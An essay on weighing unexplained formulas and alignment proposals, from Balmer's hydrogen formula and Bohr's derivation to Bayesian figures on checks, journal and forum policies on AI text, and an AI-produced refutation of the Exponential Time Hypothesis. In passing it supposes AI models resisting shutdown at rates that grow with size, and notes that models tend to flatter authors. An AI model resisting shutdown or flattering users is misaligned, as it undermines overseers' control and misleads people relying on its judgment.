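Glowing hydrogen gives off light at certain sharply defined wavelengths, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, was working with Anders Ångström's precise measurements of four of these lines. He found that he could get all four wavelengths by multiplying a single number, 3645.6, by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. (The wavelengths are in ten-millionths of a millimetre, a unit now called the ångström.)

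The fractions look unrelated until one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. The numerators are then the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. So Balmer's formula was

wavelength = 3645.6 × k²/(k² − 4), with k = 3, 4, 5, 6

It matched Ångström's measurements to within about one part in 40,000.

A strict reader in 1885 could have found plenty wrong with Balmer's formula. Balmer had taken the constant 3645.6 from the measurements and couldn't say what k stood for in a hydrogen atom. He wrote that he had "gradually arrived" at the formula, but didn't say how many others he had tried. When he set k to 7, he got a line he had never heard of, and he excused this by suggesting that the temperature might be wrong for producing it or that the formula might not apply generally.

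Balmer then learned from a colleague, Professor Hagenbach, that astronomers and physicists had measured more hydrogen lines, mostly in the ultraviolet. The table compares the formula with H. W. Vogel's measurements and with modern values.

| k | Balmer's formula | Vogel's measurement | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | 3970.1 |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 | 3889.1 |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | 3835.4 |
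| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | 3797.9 |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3769 | 3770.6 |

All five of Balmer's values are closer to the modern ones than Vogel's measurements were. This is strong evidence for his formula if Balmer hadn't seen those measurements. A reader might have doubted that, because Balmer opens the paper by saying he used Vogel's ultraviolet data. But he also listed wavelengths for every k up to 17 for future observers to test. By 1913 astronomers had seen 33 lines of the series in the light of some stars.

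Balmer also guessed, less successfully, that replacing the 4 with 9, 16 and so on, while keeping 3645.6, would give further series of lines. With 9, his formula puts a line at about 8,333 ångströms, but the real one is near 18,750.

### Bohr's derivation

Nobody could explain the formula for 28 years. Then Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The atom emits light when the electron drops from orbit k to a lower orbit n, and the light's frequency is the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, h. This gives

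frequency = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/n² − 1/k²)

where m is the electron's mass and e its charge, in the units of the time. Balmer's lines come from electrons that drop to the second orbit, so his 4 is 2². His guess about other series failed because the constant in front of his formula also depends on n.

When Balmer's formula is rewritten to give frequencies instead of wavelengths, its constant factor is four times the speed of light divided by 3645.6 ångströms, or 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr calculated this factor as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ from the measured values of m, e and h. His result was about 6% too low, which was within the experimental error, since an error of 1% in h alone changes the answer by 3%. Bohr's number was much less accurate than Balmer's, but it was better evidence for a theory because Bohr hadn't fitted it to hydrogen's spectrum.

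Bohr's theory would have lost marks too. He assumed that when a nucleus captures an electron, the light emitted has half the frequency of the electron's final orbit. Using the full frequency would have made the Rydberg constant four times too small. His reason was that the electron starts with an orbital frequency of zero, so half the final frequency is the average of the two. This is a thin justification for such an important choice, and Bohr admitted he would have to return to it.

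The theory's other successes were more convincing. Astronomers had seen lines in the star ζ Puppis that they attributed to hydrogen, although Balmer's formula accounted for only every second one. Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost both electrons and were capturing one again. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which makes the factor in front of the formula four times as large and puts the lines in the right places. He also expected series in the far ultraviolet and infrared, which physicists later found.

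A reader who stopped at the first failed check would have dismissed Balmer's formula because k had no physical meaning, without checking its predictions. Koide's formula for particle masses may be a similar case today, or a coincidence.

### Prout's useful mistake

William Prout's rule that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's was false. A strict reader could have refuted it with chlorine alone, which has an atomic weight of about 35.5.

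Yet, as Good pointed out, far more atomic weights lie close to whole numbers than chance would produce. If the weights were unrelated to whole numbers, the probability of as many close matches as he counted would be about one in 16 million. The explanation for this pattern also accounts for chlorine, which is a mixture of atoms that each have a total of 35 or 37 protons and neutrons.

Good advised scientists to "smudge" a hypothesis before throwing it away, that is, to ask whether a less exact version survives. He thought they should often say that a hypothesis was "shown to be inexact" instead of "rejected". Suppose a theorist predicts that the rate at which AI models resist shutdown will triple with each tenfold increase in size, and researchers find that it grows by a factor of 2.6 each time. The prediction has failed, but such steady growth would still be worth investigating. To keep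 smudging from becoming an excuse, the theorist should record the original prediction as a miss and test the looser version on new models.

Good also credited numerology with helping to start several great theories, including those of gravitation and quantum mechanics, so a failed check should lower our confidence in an idea without ending the inquiry. These successes don't show that an unexplained formula is likely to be right, because people remember Kepler and Balmer and forget thousands of useless formulas.

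### How much a pass is worth

Bad proposals get through mainly because there are so many of them. Suppose that one proposal in 200 is sound, and that 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones pass a certain check. Nobody has measured these figures for alignment proposals, so they are only an illustration. Of 20,000 proposals, 100 are sound and 19,900 are not:

| | Sound | Unsound | Share of those left that are sound |
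|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Pass one check | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Pass two independent checks | 81 | about 50 | 62% |

If 1 in 200 proposals is sound, and a fairly good check passes 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones, a proposal that passes is still about 92% likely to be unsound. Passing multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 18, but that only raises them from 1:199 to 18:199.

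The last row assumes that the checks are independent, and real checks rarely are. An author who is good at stating a claim clearly is probably also good at listing free parameters and naming a result that would refute the theory. Suppose 40% of the unsound proposals that pass the first check also pass the second. Then 398 unsound proposals remain instead of 50, and only about 17% of the proposals that pass both checks are sound.

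Checks that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. A reader can do most of the first, second and fourth checks by reading the proposal, so a skilled writer can prepare for all three at once. The third depends on dated versions and the fifth on how events turned out, which are harder for a writer to control.

The same figures show why failing one check should not rule a proposal out. If a sound proposal has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five, so a reader who demanded a perfect score would reject about two in five sound proposals. Still, failing one check reduces a typical proposal's chance of being sound from one in 200 to about one in 1,900, which is a good reason to spend less time on it.

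### Writing to the criteria

These figures would also change once authors knew what readers were looking for. In *How Will We Judge?*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes a similar problem in universities, where researchers now often disclose how they used AI in a paper. He expects that once hiring committees judge people by these disclosures, researchers will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

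Making predictions that are almost certain to come true is probably the easiest way to satisfy a checklist. An author could register ten predictions such as "At least one leading AI model will give a harmful answer in a published test next year". If the theory gives each prediction a 99% chance and everyone else gives it 95%, ten successes multiply the odds on the theory by only (0.99/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5. A single surprising success can triple the odds. Readers can catch this by asking someone who doesn't believe the theory to forecast the same events before they happen.

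An author can meet the other criteria just as cheaply:

- The author names a result that would refute the theory, but it is one that no one expects under any theory.
- The author promises to give something up if the test fails, but it is a minor assumption that nobody cares about.
- The author admits to a few small failures to make the record look complete, and leaves out the embarrassing one.
- The author includes a machine-checked proof, but it covers an easy lemma and not the safety claim.

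The criteria need not be secret. An honest author who reads them may add a measurement procedure or a sharper forecast, which improves the proposal. A criterion is weak if an unsound proposal can meet it without becoming sounder. Anyone can write "This theory is falsifiable", but it is hard to predict a surprising experimental result without understanding something about the system.

Live questions are also hard to prepare for, but a poor answer is evidence about the author, and the theorem may still be correct. Fortnow quotes a statement on hiring in which a group of theorists recommend judging candidates on at most three recent works and testing how thoroughly they understand them, for example in a blackboard talk. A reader could similarly ask an alignment theorist what would happen to the main result without its second assumption.

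### Fluent mathematics has become cheap

A long, tidy derivation used to show at least that someone had made an effort. Suppose that half of all sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones once had polished mathematics. Polish would then have multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by ten. If AI models have raised those shares to 90% and 80%, polish now multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence of soundness.

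LessWrong, where many people post alignment proposals, has responded with rules about wording. Its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) requires authors to put AI-written text, including human writing that a model has substantially revised, in a labelled block that names the model. A detector automatically rejects posts that appear to contain too much unlabelled AI text.

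The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim should not have to reply that a model wrote that sentence. Some established writers objected that they dictate their posts and let a model tidy them up, and the moderators agreed that such light editing was fine.

The rules deliberately do not cover ideas, so an author may use an argument that a model came up with if they put it in their own words. A post can therefore be nonsense even if it follows the rules, or contain a correct theorem even if it breaks them.

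*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, by the LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025), gives advice on testing the ideas themselves. It is for people who have become convinced, often during a long conversation with a chatbot, that they have made a major discovery. The easiest test is to show the work to a different model with no memory of the conversation, without revealing whose work it is, because models tend to flatter authors. People should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it. The next steps are to turn the idea into a precise hypothesis, publish a prediction, run the experiment, and only then write a short summary and ask others for feedback.

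The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment, and thought it more useful to ask whether people know the current state of their field. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that anyone who had been fooled would assume the exceptions applied to them. The trade-off is real, because requiring a hypothesis and an experiment could also exclude work like that of Balmer, who had no theory and ran no experiments. The advice makes an exception for pure mathematics, and eggsyntax adds that a model's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

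arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals review them, limits quantity instead. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced on 1 October that each person could submit at most two papers a month. The site had received 40,363 submissions in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Earlier in the year, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked what a model wrote, for instance those who cited papers that don't exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity liked the idea but doubted it could be enforced at scale.

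The limit protects moderators' time, but it applies to good and bad papers alike. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting, since it restricts only the submitter. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to volunteers' availability, when AI lets researchers get from a question to a result in days.

### When the AI is right

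In October 2026 an AI model at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had guided computer science research for almost 30 years. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, and according to the hypothesis, every method of solving the puzzle takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed positive number c.

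*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, which Fortnow co-writes, explains that the model found a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker version that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own proof, and other researchers soon posted simpler ones.

A reader who judged by appearances would have rejected OpenAI's refutation of a computer science hypothesis proposed in 1999. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, called the first version of the refutation completely unreadable. He and other experts produced a clearer version before OpenAI announced the result.

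Unreadable proofs are nothing new. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 checking every step of a handwritten proof, then having nothing to say when asked for the intuition behind it. Some other celebrated proofs were so difficult that Fortnow gave up on fully understanding them and trusted the people who had.

The number of failed attempts also matters less for a proof than for a formula, because a valid proof remains valid however many invalid ones came before it. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, and that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. If the solutions had been formulas matching a measured constant, thousands of failures would have made the successes much less impressive.

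Readers still have to check what a theorem states. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. The hypothesis is false, but concluding that this method would help engineers solve real puzzles faster requires a bridging assumption that fails.

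The same approach works for an alignment proposal written by an AI model. The reader checks the proof, then tests the bridging assumptions. Knowing who wrote each proposal may help the reader decide which to look at first, but it can't replace either step.

### Cheap checks first, experts last

Few people are able to judge a difficult alignment proposal, so it makes sense to use their time last. A funder or journal could work in this order:

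1. Spend a few minutes writing down the central claim and looking for quantities that nobody can measure.
2. Ask an AI model that has had no contact with the author to look for errors, and confirm any serious ones by hand.
3. Compare the dated versions, run any proof files, and send the author the four questions about refutation.
4. Count the choices behind the result and score the predictions, which may take a day or more.
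5. Ask an expert to read whatever is left.

With the earlier figures, two independent checks would reduce 200 proposals to one or two. If an expert needs a day to review each one, that saves almost 200 days. Even if the checks overlap as much as in the correlated example, only about five proposals would remain.

As an exception to the order, a proposal with a dated, surprising prediction that came true should go straight to an expert, regardless of which earlier checks it failed. Under this rule, someone would have taken Balmer's formula seriously as soon as the ultraviolet lines matched.

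The two checks that produce this saving also reject 19% of the sound proposals, so authors need a way to appeal. The reviewer should tell them which check the proposal failed and what would change the decision. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's reasoning should then reassess the proposal, but only if the author points to a misunderstanding or supplies something new, such as a measurement or a successful prediction. Without that condition, authors could resubmit the same text until it happened to pass.

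Appealing shouldn't reduce the number of other papers an author can submit. Avasthi points out that rejected papers count towards arXiv's monthly limit, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's allowance. A separate allowance for appeals would avoid this without letting anyone flood the reviewers.
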